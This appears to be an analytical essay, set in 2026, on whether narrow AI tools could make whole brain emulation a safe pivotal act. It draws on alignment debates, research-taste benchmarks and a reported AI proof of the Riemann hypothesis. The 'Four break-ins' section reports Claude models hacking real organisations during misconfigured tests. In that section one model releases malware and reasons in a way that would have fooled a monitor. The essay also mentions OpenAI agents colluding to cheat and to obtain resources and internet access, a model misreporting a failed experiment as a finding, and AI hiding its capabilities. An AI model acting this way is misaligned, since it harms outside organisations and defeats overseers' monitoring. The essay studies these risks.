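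If the skill carried over, neuroscience would benefit even more than AI research, because experiments on living tissue are so slow. If a project were expected to need 100 rounds of month-long organoid experiments, cutting the number of rounds by a factor of 2.3 would shorten the work from more than eight years to less than four. So once people have decided what to measure and how to score it, an AI could probably choose many of the experiments.

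It is less clear that an AI could take over the decisions about what to measure. *TasteVal* does not test choosing problems, and its tasks come with quick, reliable scores. The obvious score for an organoid project is how well the emulation matches the recordings, but an emulation can match them well and still be missing a cause. An AI that reaches high scores with less than half the experiments could reach a misleading one just as quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the result for an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the human experts in the comparison had been able to see their scores.

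Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by originality, and none contained a component that didn't already exist in the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so the result may reflect the tasks as much as the AI systems.

A more specific weakness, which matters for tracing faults, is that Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much the results varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. In brain emulation, someone who skipped that measurement could spend months looking for the cause of a disagreement that was only noise.

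### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a broader test using its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings.

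An earlier round in October had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best score that month was 65%, meaning that the work met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to a person (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would still have rejected that work or sent it back. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding, and worse on anything that called for judgement.

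One failure from that round resembles the problem of finding what a scan has missed. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra gave them too small a budget for their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities. The equivalent mistake in emulation would be to stain tissue badly, find no receptors at 22% of the synapses, and report a new type of synapse.

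Epoch's results suggest that, for now, people would have to choose the problems and decide what a surprising result means. This division of work might not last, because the top score rose by about 17 points between the two rounds. Epoch has also dropped one chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try.

Two narrower tests support the same conclusion. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, models see 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and try to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The best model Anthropic tested was right 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with the preferred choices 77% of the time. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models can invent a training technique as good as one in a human paper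 they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. The test covered only one technique, but of these tests it comes closest to asking an AI to find something that nobody has told it to look for.

The models in these tests are all general systems that can write code, read papers and hold a conversation, so their successes don't show that a passively safe AI could do the remaining work. (Whether AI systems that do original science are already unsafe is a separate question.) A project that relied on weak AI would have to leave these judgements to people or divide them among systems too limited to be dangerous.

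### Can weak parts make a strong whole?

The engineer K. Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of molecular nanotechnology, thinks people can divide even research into separate tasks. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes a future economy of AI services. Each service carries out a bounded task with limited time and resources, delivers its result and stops. One might propose designs, another test them and another look for flaws, with people deciding what to ask for. Together the services could do anything people expect of a superintelligence, including developing better services, although none would be an agent with long-term plans of its own.

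Drexler's picture is encouraging about safety, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim about weak AI, because a collection of services that can do all of science is not weak. If the collection is safe, that's because of how people have arranged it, and Yudkowsky says the same of any AI able to perform a pivotal act. Emulation would be a counterexample only if it needed a much smaller collection, whose combined abilities were too limited to do great harm.

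The writer Gwern Branwen doubts that such arrangements will last. His 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that companies that use agents will tend to win, because a tool that has to wait for a person to approve each step is slower than an agent that acts on its own. Agents should also be better at thinking, because they can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and which experiments to try. Davidad's microscope is a small example of this, since it works better by returning to the places where the tracing is uncertain.

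That microscope only chooses between patches of tissue, so letting it choose is harmless. Gwern's argument is more serious for the jobs remaining at the end, which involve choosing experiments and eventually whole lines of research. But the argument is about incentives, and a project willing to be slower could refuse to build an agent.

Keeping people in the process is not enough by itself. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger points out that goal-directed behaviour can arise from several systems interacting, even if no single system has the goal. He adds that people who carry messages between the parts of such a system don't necessarily understand what it is doing. Suppose a planning AI asks for a modified virus to label neurons, a second AI writes the protocol, and a technician carries out every step. She could have stopped at any point, but she may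 not know whether the virus would do anything besides label neurons.

*TasteVal* offers some evidence on whether dividing the work makes an AI system weaker. Jaffe and Sherburn had one copy of Claude Opus 4.8 design experiments and a separate copy carry them out, with two AI monitors checking the messages between them. They also had a single agent do everything. The divided system scored 0.84 and the single agent scored 0.80, which is no real difference. So people can divide research between AI systems without losing much ability, as Drexler would hope, but for the same reason they can't assume that a divided system is less capable of harm. However, both copies were the same general model, and nobody has run a comparable test with narrow systems.

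The question also applies to the uploads. In a comment under the dialogue, davidad said that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories, and that Yudkowsky thought this made them useless for reducing the danger from AI. Davidad was less sure, and thought they might be enough if "factored cognition" works, the idea that people can split hard thinking into small pieces that each need little memory. But he still doubted that they would save the world, and gave this as part of the reason he was no longer pursuing uploading.

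### When division keeps a project safe

A system made of several AI programs stays weak mainly because each program is trained narrowly. If one program has learned to trace neurons only from images of brain slices, and another only predicts protein densities, it is hard to see how the two together could form a plan against their operators. Bensinger's argument applies fully when the parts are general models that could each understand the entire project. A laboratory can move from the first arrangement to the second without noticing, by replacing an old tracing program with a general model that does the job better.

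Somebody also has to check the outputs by a method that doesn't share the program's faults. If two independent checks each miss 10% of a tracing program's errors, only 1% of the errors will get past both. If the second check misses the same errors as the first, the figure stays at 10%. E11 Bio's protein labels give tracing an independent check. A general model would be a poor judge of its own project, since models in Epoch's November test preferred their own output to better work by people.

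People also have to understand how the parts join. They need to know what a tracing program's output means, why the next stage requires it and what a suspicious result would look like, though not how the program works inside. Neuroscientists can manage this for tracing and imaging. The structure-to-function map is much harder, and if Byrnes is right, they don't yet have this understanding of it. He spends whole days on questions such as why some neurons in a mouse's auditory cortex have oxytocin receptors. Until somebody can answer such questions, nobody can tell whether an AI's model of those neurons leaves out something that matters or includes something it shouldn't.

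This understanding is also the part a project in a hurry would be most tempted to skip. In the earlier example, AI cut a round of research from 100 days to 14.5, and people spent ten of those 14.5 days, or about 70% of the time, working out what was missing. A general model that could do even a mediocre job of that work would look very attractive.

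## Are AI systems that do original science already unsafe?

Whether a project could safely give its hardest questions to a general model depends on how capable a model can be before it becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky's argument holds only if models become dangerous at a lower level of capability than emulation requires. When he published the argument in 2022, no AI had made the kind of discovery he was worried about, so he had to guess what else such an AI could do, whereas in 2026 people could start to observe it.

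### A theorem on the list of small events

Arbital's entry on pivotal acts lists events too small to qualify, including making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the hypothesis.

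The classification has held up. The proof did not solve the alignment problem, stop anybody from building stronger AI, or cause a catastrophe. In an old thought experiment, which LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively traces to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis does cause one. It turns the whole solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. That story assumes an AI with almost unlimited power, which Claude did not have, so the harmless outcome is hardly a test of what a more powerful AI would do with the same request.

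Given the outcome, Ngo's suggestion that an AI might be better suited to mathematics than to taking over the world now looks like a good guess.

It is harder to say whether Claude used what Yudkowsky calls deep problem-solving, the kind that invents new concepts and that he considers dangerous. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge describes combining two quite different ideas in a simple setting and steering towards the right generalisation, after which Claude far outpaced him. If this was deep problem-solving, it happened in a system that has not overpowered anybody, and the link between depth and danger is weaker than Yudkowsky supposed. But he had always allowed that an AI might prove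 great theorems by recombining enormous numbers of shallow patterns. Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains the new ideas mathematicians hoped for.

### Certain, and barely understood

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The proof ran to 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes how he checked it on his university's servers. All the files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He then ran the proof through Lean's core checking program, and ran the 1,484,729 declarations behind the theorems through a second, independently written checker. Neither found an error, and he finished the day after the announcement.

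Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein has also been writing a guide for human readers, with help from three AI systems. Its second version is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not fully prove. So mathematicians knew the theorem was true before they could explain why, and they didn't have to trust Claude. A Claude that wanted to deceive them could have refused to help, but it could not have gotten two sound checkers to accept a false theorem. People only had to judge for themselves whether the formal statement in Lean correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.

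Arbital's entry describes a more cautious version of this arrangement, an oracle boxed in so tightly that it can only prove theorems its makers chose beforehand. Once a machine has verified a proof, the makers discard the proof so that no message from the AI can get out. The entry identifies no way to use this oracle to save the world, but says MIRI would make such a device a high priority if anybody found such a use.

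Nobody can confine an emulation project like that. A mathematician can write down what counts as a proof, but nobody can write down, in a form a computer could check, what counts as a sane and faithful copy of a person. If an untrusted AI supplied a sabotaged emulation, there would be no second checker to reject it. The proof therefore shows that people can safely accept brilliant work from a system they don't trust when the work can be checked this way. Tracing neurons comes close to meeting that condition, but finding out what a scan has missed does not.

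### Uranium at 15%

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky calling the theorem the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and comparing the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15% (weapons need about 90%). Yudkowsky accepted that one could call such a stockpile not immediately deadly, but he feared that the process might continue.

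The theorem can be both a small event and a canary, because proving it would change the world very little, but a system that could prove it might be able to do other things too. Similarly, running a mile in under four minutes changes little, but someone who can do it would probably do well in other races.

By the standard formula for enrichment work, enriching natural uranium to 15% takes nearly nine tenths of the work needed to make it weapons-grade. Engineers can calculate this because they understand enrichment. Nobody has a formula for how far a theorem-proving AI is from one that could overpower humanity, so Yudkowsky's uranium comparison expresses his worry without giving any independent reason to think the remaining distance is short.

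His stated reason is that the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which includes making better AI. If he's right, the stages of emulation with clear tests, such as tracing, should benefit too. But no one can definitely test a whole upload or a theory of which brain chemicals matter, so by his reasoning the methods behind the proof would help AI research more than the hardest part of emulation.

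Williams suggests, conversely, that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, so an AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Forecasters did badly here, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use AI up to the edge of danger and then stop. According to Yudkowsky, a week before the proof appeared, forecasts put it in 2035. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or people would solve any further Millennium problem, one of a famous set with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year. Asked for the odds of a proof within 40 days, Claude answered 0.05%. If the danger threshold is a capability like this one, people may not learn that an AI has crossed it until afterwards.

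### Four break-ins

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems belonging to other organisations.

In each case, the company was testing a model's hacking ability. The model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden information. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because somebody had misconfigured the test environment. The models worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours, without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released products.

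Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise and attacked it. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and broke into outside accounts. It stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, but when Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually carried on, so its stopping may have been luck. Anthropic has studied the fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, in less depth.

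Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model's written reasoning kept describing the environment as a simulation. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding story, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic also edited the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it usually went ahead and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

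In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had decided that the models were misaligned in two ways. Their reasoning was biased towards interpretations of the evidence that let them continue, and they pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no attempt at concealment and no coordination between models. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

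Other incidents that year did involve coordination. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how groups of OpenAI's agents worked together over the summer to cheat on tasks and to obtain resources and internet access.

### Harm is not the same as overpowering humanity

In Yudkowsky's argument, "dangerous" means able to kill everybody or take permanent control. None of these models came close to doing either. They behaved badly, but bad behaviour is evidence of what a system will do and only indirect evidence of how much it can do, since even a very weak program can behave terribly.

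*AGI Ruin* describes an AI that hacks enough computers to build something smarter than itself. The 2026 models could break into real organisations' computers, working for many hours without help, but Anthropic's account contains no sign that they could have built a smarter successor on those computers. They have some of the abilities Yudkowsky describes, and nobody knows how hard the rest are to achieve.

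The incidents are also evidence against calling the general models of 2026 passively safe in any reassuring sense. The damage Mythos 5 did was limited partly because the model was only trying to finish an exercise. A model with the same abilities and more harmful goals could presumably have done much more. Anthropic relies on software that blocks dangerous requests and on monitors that watch what its models do. It found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning would have led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. People have to keep these defences working, as they do the safety features of a reactor. General models may therefore no longer be weak enough to be harmless, even though they are still some way from being able to overpower humanity.

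An emulation project could tolerate some danger from its AI. An AI that could at worst do as much damage as a skilled criminal gang would need guarding, but it would not be the kind Yudkowsky says every pivotal act requires.

### Christiano's order of events

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), partly a response to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano predicted that AI would become very useful for research before it became catastrophically dangerous. He wrote that by the time an AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, earlier systems would have either "radically advanced the state of human R&D" or killed people "in more boring ways".

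He predicted that no AI system would go straight from being harmless to being able to build nanotechnology, but he agreed with Yudkowsky that AI had a good chance of eventually disempowering humanity on purpose. He also thought very strong systems might arrive soon after weak ones.

One of his reasons is that developers constantly reward AI systems for doing impressive things, so training should weed out the kind of AI Yudkowsky often imagines, which hides its abilities while it waits for a chance to cause trouble. As a result, people should see slightly less impressive achievements before they see nanotechnology. Another reason, close to the decomposition reply, is that he expected early AI systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in big collaborations that at first include many people. He thought Yudkowsky's argument that a pivotal act can't be practised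 didn't address systems of that kind.

So far, superhuman research has come before broad real-world autonomy, roughly as Christiano predicted, at least in mathematics. In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (2026), Josh Snider calls this order lucky, since AI companies had been training for both. He takes the proof as evidence that there is a period in which AI can do research beyond human ability and people can still trust it to work unsupervised. A commenter asked how research differs from real-world autonomy, and whether Snider only meant that no robot had moved. The question is fair, because models got into companies' computers that year without any robots.

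*AGI Ruin* had already answered optimism of this kind. In it, Yudkowsky argues that safety below the threshold is weak evidence about behaviour above it, because a more capable system has new options and some problems will appear only then. His example is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its makers. If we guess that this deception appears about as early as the average problem of superintelligence, around half of those problems will first appear after it. Christiano replied that researchers can deliberately produce deception in weaker systems and study it there. He also expected capability to rise gradually during training, without the drastic jump that Yudkowsky describes.

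The break-ins partly support both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults in earlier models, much as Christiano would expect. But its pre-release checks did not show that the faults could be this severe, which is a small-scale example of Yudkowsky's point. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's later models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time instead of 80%. The company is cautious about what this improvement means because the test really was a simulation.

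However, Christiano's claim is mostly about which abilities come first, while Yudkowsky's is mostly about whether good behaviour will last. A weak pivotal act depends only on which abilities come first, because if the system that delivers it really can't overpower humanity, it doesn't matter how the system would behave if it could.

It is hard to tell whether existing models are unable to overpower humanity or just haven't tried. Suppose you thought there was a 10% chance that some existing model could do it, and a 20% chance that it would have tried by now if it could. Seeing no attempt should lower your 10% only to about 8%. A year without an attempt is therefore weak evidence about the threshold, and direct tests of what a model can do are much better.

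### Claude is not AlphaFold

Almost all of this evidence concerns general models. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that the proof came from patient prompting of an unreleased Anthropic system, and that the models that broke into companies were also versions of Claude. None of these incidents involved a tracing program, and it is hard to imagine how one could have been involved. AlphaFold and similar systems have produced first-rate science for years, and nobody has needed to ask whether they believed they were in a simulation.

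The kind of system that proved the theorem still gives Yudkowsky's argument some support. Mathematics was about the best case for a specialised machine, because it has exact rules and is easy for a machine to practise, yet the breakthrough came from a family of models that also write software and break into computers. His example of the red and blue cars would lead you to expect this from companies building AI in the usual way. But the result doesn't show that a specialised system couldn't have done the same work, and a plan for emulation could deliberately use narrow programs even if companies find general ones more convenient.

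We have the least evidence about the kind of science that brain emulation most needs. Emulation research requires tissue, microscopes and decisions about what to measure, none of which a mathematical proof needs. Tests of research judgement by Anthropic and Epoch also suggest that models are much weaker when nobody gives them a well-defined goal. No AI has yet discovered a structure-to-function map for any mammal, and we can't infer from results in mathematics whether the system that eventually does so will be more like AlphaFold or the AI that Yudkowsky fears.

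### What would change the odds

Two findings together would count heavily against Yudkowsky. The first is that an AI had worked out how to turn scans of mouse tissue into accurate models, which then predicted recordings the AI had not been given and the effects of stimulating single neurons. The second is that a separate team, with full access and permission to retrain the AI for these tasks, could not get it to hack, manipulate people or improve itself at anything like a dangerous level. Without the retraining, the team would learn only what the system was inclined to do. If the system were also narrow, the decomposition reply would have passed one of its hardest tests.

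Yudkowsky's argument would be stronger if models could not do that kind of neuroscience until they could also run their own AI research without people, or take and keep control of large numbers of computers. A single model with both kinds of ability could be a coincidence of how companies train. It would be much stronger evidence if well-funded teams repeatedly failed to get the neuroscience from narrower systems, or if a program trained only on data from neural tissue began to make plans about its operators when nobody had intended it to.

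A general model could spoil either test by hiding what it can do. Snider doubts Alpöge would have noticed if Claude had told him the Riemann hypothesis was beyond it. Christiano's argument about training makes systematic hiding less likely, but an evaluator who sees a single poor score can't rule it out. A poor score at hacking is much easier to believe when the program was trained only on brain slices.

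## Would emulation built with weak AI come in time to be decisive?

Even if every tool in an emulation project turns out to be harmless, the uploads would still have to arrive before somebody builds a catastrophic AI, with enough time left to do something about it. Emulation could come too late even if narrow tools brought it forward by decades.

### Fifteen years that the tools can't shorten

Imagine that emulation would take 60 years without AI, that its steps have to follow one another, and that narrow tools make three quarters of the work ten times as fast. The last quarter goes at its old pace. The project then takes

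45 ÷ 10 + 15 = 19.5 years.

The tools would save 40 years, but 15 of the remaining years involve work they can't speed up, so even infinitely fast tools could not bring the total below 15 years.

Once the tools are this good, improving them further helps little. Raising the speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold would save about four more years, while extending the tenfold speed-up to just a third of the slow work would save four and a half.

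The slow work would probably include growing tissue, testing uploads of animals, and working out why a simulation behaves differently from the brain it came from. Some of this can go only as fast as the biology allows. The rest depends on people having the right ideas, and a stronger general AI might shorten it. But an AI with good ideas about neuroscience would probably speed up AI research at least as much, since many AI experiments need only computers. The emulation project has to finish before stronger AI arrives, so it can't rely on that AI to speed up its slowest work.

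### 2033 or 2075

If the imaginary project began in December 2026, it would finish in 2046. Most forecasts place AGI much earlier. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite independent experts whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research run from 2028 to 2033. They think substantially superhuman AI might follow within months or a few years.

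MIRI's 2024 strategy update includes an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers. Their median forecast for AGI was nine years away, or 2032, and their mean was 14.6 years, or 2038. Most expected it in under ten years, but one said 52 years, or 2075. These forecasts predate the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came years earlier than forecasters expected, so the early dates probably deserve more weight now than they did then.

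Forecasts for emulation are fewer and vaguer. Davidad hoped in 2023 for uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding, and Schons expects the first human emulation within the next few decades. A commenter on MIRI's strategy update thought uploading was "many decades away" and extremely dangerous AI only a few years away, and concluded that it would be better to slow AI down. Even 2040 is seven years after the latest of the experts' medians. To finish by the end of 2033, the imaginary project would need tools that made about 98% of its work, instead of 75%, ten times as fast.

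The wide spread of dates is the best argument for trying anyway. If AGI comes in 2075, the imaginary project finishes 29 years before it with the tools, in 2046, but too late without them, in 2086. The tools change which comes first only if AGI arrives between those two dates. Someone who puts a 10% chance on that should think the tools add ten percentage points to the chance that uploads come first. That gain may be well worth the money, but it is much too small to make the project a plan to rely on.

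### What the uploads would have to do next

Uploads don't stop anyone from building AI just by existing. To be decisive, they would have to:

1. learn and remember well enough to do original research, which davidad doubted the first ones could;
2. think fast enough, or in large enough numbers, to get ahead of the people building AI;
3. solve alignment, or find a reliable way to detect and stop dangerous projects;
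4. get everybody who could build a catastrophic AI to accept the result, or force them to.

The speed of uploads determines how early they have to arrive. Suppose alignment takes twenty years of sequential thought. Uploads running at 10,000 times normal speed would finish in less than a day. At five times normal speed, the limit predicted in the 2026 memo, they would need four years. Uploads that started work at that speed in 2046 would therefore help only if AGI came after 2050.

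Uploads might also be poor value. One reader of davidad's plan guessed that an upload able to talk about as fast as a chatbot writes would need a machine costing around $3 billion, and could hardly compete with 10 or even 100 people in an office. The reader later admitted that the figure was ten times too high, but $300 million is still a lot to pay for one researcher. Another reader replied that the brain's neurons are an inefficient way of doing many useful calculations, so researchers who understood those calculations could run them directly on chips at far less expense. The first reader answered that the more you simplify an upload, the closer it gets to a "biology-inspired nonhuman AGI". Simplifying safely would also require the theory of the brain that Byrnes wants, which is likely to be part of the slow work.

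The first reader's best objection concerned the last item on the list. Not building strong AGI is already an available safety strategy, and it would work perfectly if everybody followed it. The reader was sure that not everybody would, and asked why anyone expected people to be more likely to follow the advice of uploads.

If uploads found a way to build safe AI that was no slower or more expensive than the dangerous way, companies could accept it more easily than a request to stop. But if the safe method took an extra year, a careless company would have a reason to skip it, and one such company would be enough to cause a disaster. The uploads would then have to build a safe and very powerful AI before anyone else built a dangerous one, or police the other projects, as Bensinger proposed. Policing takes legal authority or force, and the uploads would have to get either from people.

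### Would stopping the rivals give them time?

A forum writer argued that uploads might have to hurry even if every rival were stopped. In the writer's scenario, a limited AI shuts down all competing projects, uploads a design team and keeps its members sane indefinitely. The writer thought the team could still face "internal time pressure", which comes from its own side rather than from other AIs.

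In one version of the story, the United Nations Security Council authorises the shutdown, and a global electorate must then quickly choose the goals of a far more powerful AI. Most of the proposals are good, but one has an unnoticed flaw that would lead humanity to die out contentedly over a few dozen generations. Avoiding it depends on somebody finding the flaw before the choice is final.

One reader objected that an act that doesn't buy ample time is by definition not pivotal. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky counts uploading his fifty researchers as pivotal, although they might still fail. The post's writer agreed with the second reader and kept the argument, but changed the title. The original title had used the term "pivotal act" for a shutdown that might not be a good thing.

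The story assumes this pressure, so it isn't evidence that such pressure is likely. But the pressure is easy to imagine in a real project. A government that had spent $100 billion might demand results before the next election. Patients might demand the cures that a powerful AI could find. Uploads might quarrel after working together for what felt to them like decades.

### If governments stopped the race

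One reader of Critch's first post on pivotal acts described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, while someone who already ruled the world would need no new technology. Any realistic plan needs some of each, and the more it has of one, the less it needs of the other.

A worldwide halt to AI development would supply enormous political ability. Weak tools would then not have to keep ahead of AI development, so they would need to be useful but not pivotal.

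In Time magazine in March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. He suggested a possible exception for AI that works only on biology and does not learn from internet text. In an interview the next day, he said that alignment would not be solved in a few years and that he hoped for some way of making people smarter. He said a sane planet would shut down AI development and work on human intelligence enhancement.

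He didn't expect this to happen, and called enhancement a "Hail Mary pass". One option he listed was to slice, scan and simulate a brain, then upgrade or speed up the uploads. He thought this quite dangerous, but without "the utter lethality of artificial intelligence". All enhancement starts from human minds, and many people already have the kindness one would want in a powerful mind.

The exception for biology fits the decomposition reply well. A tracing program trained on images of brain slices would qualify, and so would a program that predicts where the receptors are. Claude would not, because it learned from text. Yudkowsky can support the biology tools without giving up his claim about weak AI, because in this plan governments perform the pivotal act, the halt, and the tools only use the time it provides. But he would have to give up the premise in *AGI Ruin* that people cannot stop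 their rivals unaided, since a successful halt would disprove it.

MIRI's update describes a similar change of mind. Until recently, the institute had much more hope in using aligned AI to stop others from building dangerous AI. By 2024 it had become more pessimistic about technical solutions, and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. It still thought its policy efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of looked worse.

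Emulation comes up in the update's footnotes. Soares suggests that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and pursue whole brain emulation or cognitive enhancement instead. Part of the appeal is bureaucratic. A regulator would find it hard to tell when AI development had become safe to resume, whereas the criteria for success in emulation are much clearer. (They are clearer only by comparison, since nobody yet has a test for a sane and faithful copy.)

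Yudkowsky and Soares go further and think humanity should first produce smarter people, then leave alignment to them. Yudkowsky has written that he no longer expects this civilisation to solve alignment, even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, unless it augments human intelligence first. If he is right, a halt without enhancement would only postpone the disaster, and tools for emulation would be among the most valuable things anyone could build during a halt.

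But he may well be too confident. One reader of the strategy update thought ordinary people could solve alignment within ten years, because a field can look hopeless until somebody finds the right concepts. Physicists spent decades searching for the ether before Einstein showed they didn't need it. On that view, a ten-year halt would be enough, and nobody would be worse off if emulation arrived after it ended.

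MIRI (2025) describes a move from technical research to raising the alarm, and MIRI has kept to that course. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports an article it published in The Hill urging the US government to lead in coordinating a global halt. Later in 2026, MIRI could cite calls for a possible slowdown from AI companies' chief executives and more than a thousand employees. These calls make a halt less far-fetched than it was in 2022, but a slowdown would fall well short of the global ban MIRI wants.

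### Emulation under a draft treaty

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have written a full draft agreement for such a halt, led by the United States and China and potentially lasting decades. Smaller measures would not give emulation enough time. They estimate that the United States might gain about six months by pausing alone before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries, without global enforcement, would probably last a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

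Even a strong agreement could fail because of a country that never joined or a secret project in one that did. Weak tools would help by shortening the time the halt has to last. If the halt had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 16% chance (0.97⁶⁰) of lasting 60 years and about a 55% chance of lasting 19.5 years. Weak tools could therefore more than triple the chance that emulation arrives during the halt, even if, without a halt, they would produce emulation more than a decade after AGI arrived.

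Scher and colleagues would leave plenty of room for such tools. Their draft limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve and may monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, unless officials grant an exception |

Sixteen H100 chips would take about a week to reach the first limit. The draft mentions medical technology and self-driving vehicles among the activities that might receive exceptions, and a project developing a large model of neural tissue could reasonably apply for one. People could also keep using existing AI systems, so the project might still ask a general model which experiment to run next. That permission is less secure because, under the draft, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training if anyone had already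 trained a model capable of catastrophic harm.

The uploads themselves would be a more awkward case, because the draft defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring "cognition, planning, learning, or taking actions", and an uploaded person presumably does all of these. By the 2026 memo's estimate, one upload would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, and the draft puts every cluster larger than 16 under monitoring. The draft would also allow the ban on AI research to expand to other approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, which might include a good theory of how the brain learns.

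A project could spend twenty years building permitted tools and then find that nobody was allowed to run the resulting emulation. A treaty meant to give emulation time would have to settle beforehand who may run uploads and how fast. Those rules would depend partly on whether anyone could trust the uploads.

### Does anything have to be pivotal?

Some critics think the search for one decisive act was a mistake. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch argues that a laboratory planning to shut down its rivals by force would harm itself long before it could carry out the plan. It would have to hire people comfortable with an adversarial attitude to the rest of the world. Other institutions would stop cooperating with it, and as it grew, its staff would begin to distrust one another. If it ever obtained a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it before anyone could intervene.

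Critch would prefer laboratories to show each surprising new capability to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate it. He does not object to all uses of force. He thinks humanity should have some means of disabling the hardware that runs an out-of-control AI, but that AGI developers should not be the ones planning to build those means.

One reader replied, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." People who favour a pivotal act usually know that governments could act instead, but expect they won't. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about Critch's example of a worldwide network of devices that would shut down any computer appearing to run rogue AI. He asked who would control it and what would happen to countries that refused to have their computers monitored. He thought a process spread across many institutions could sound gentle simply because nobody had described it in detail.

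Bensinger replied that extra steps and institutions might make a careful AI project "safer" only in the sense that it is less likely to cause a disaster itself, while a careless project overtakes it. Something similar happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when American regulators restricted testing. This reduced the harm that bad tests might do, but having too few tests did much more harm.

Christiano doubts that any single act is necessary. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argues that aligned AI systems can reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, convincingly demonstrating what unaligned AI could do, and using up opportunities an unaligned AI might have used to grow. He also thinks a laboratory powerful enough to impose even a limited ban could dictate a new world order, and that states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence.

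Small contributions can add up. If the risk of catastrophe is 50%, and each of ten measures removes 5% of whatever risk remains, the risk falls to about 30%. None of the ten would be close to pivotal in Yudkowsky's card game. But this holds only if each measure still helps when the hardest problem remains unsolved. If nearly all the risk comes from that one problem, ten measures that don't solve it will leave the risk close to 50%.

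Bensinger argues that AGI leads to disaster by default, and that no smooth process will get the world past it unless somebody deliberately acts. Another critic replied by comparing AI safety to safety at a nuclear power station, which comes mostly from many layers of protection and very little from heroic firefighters.

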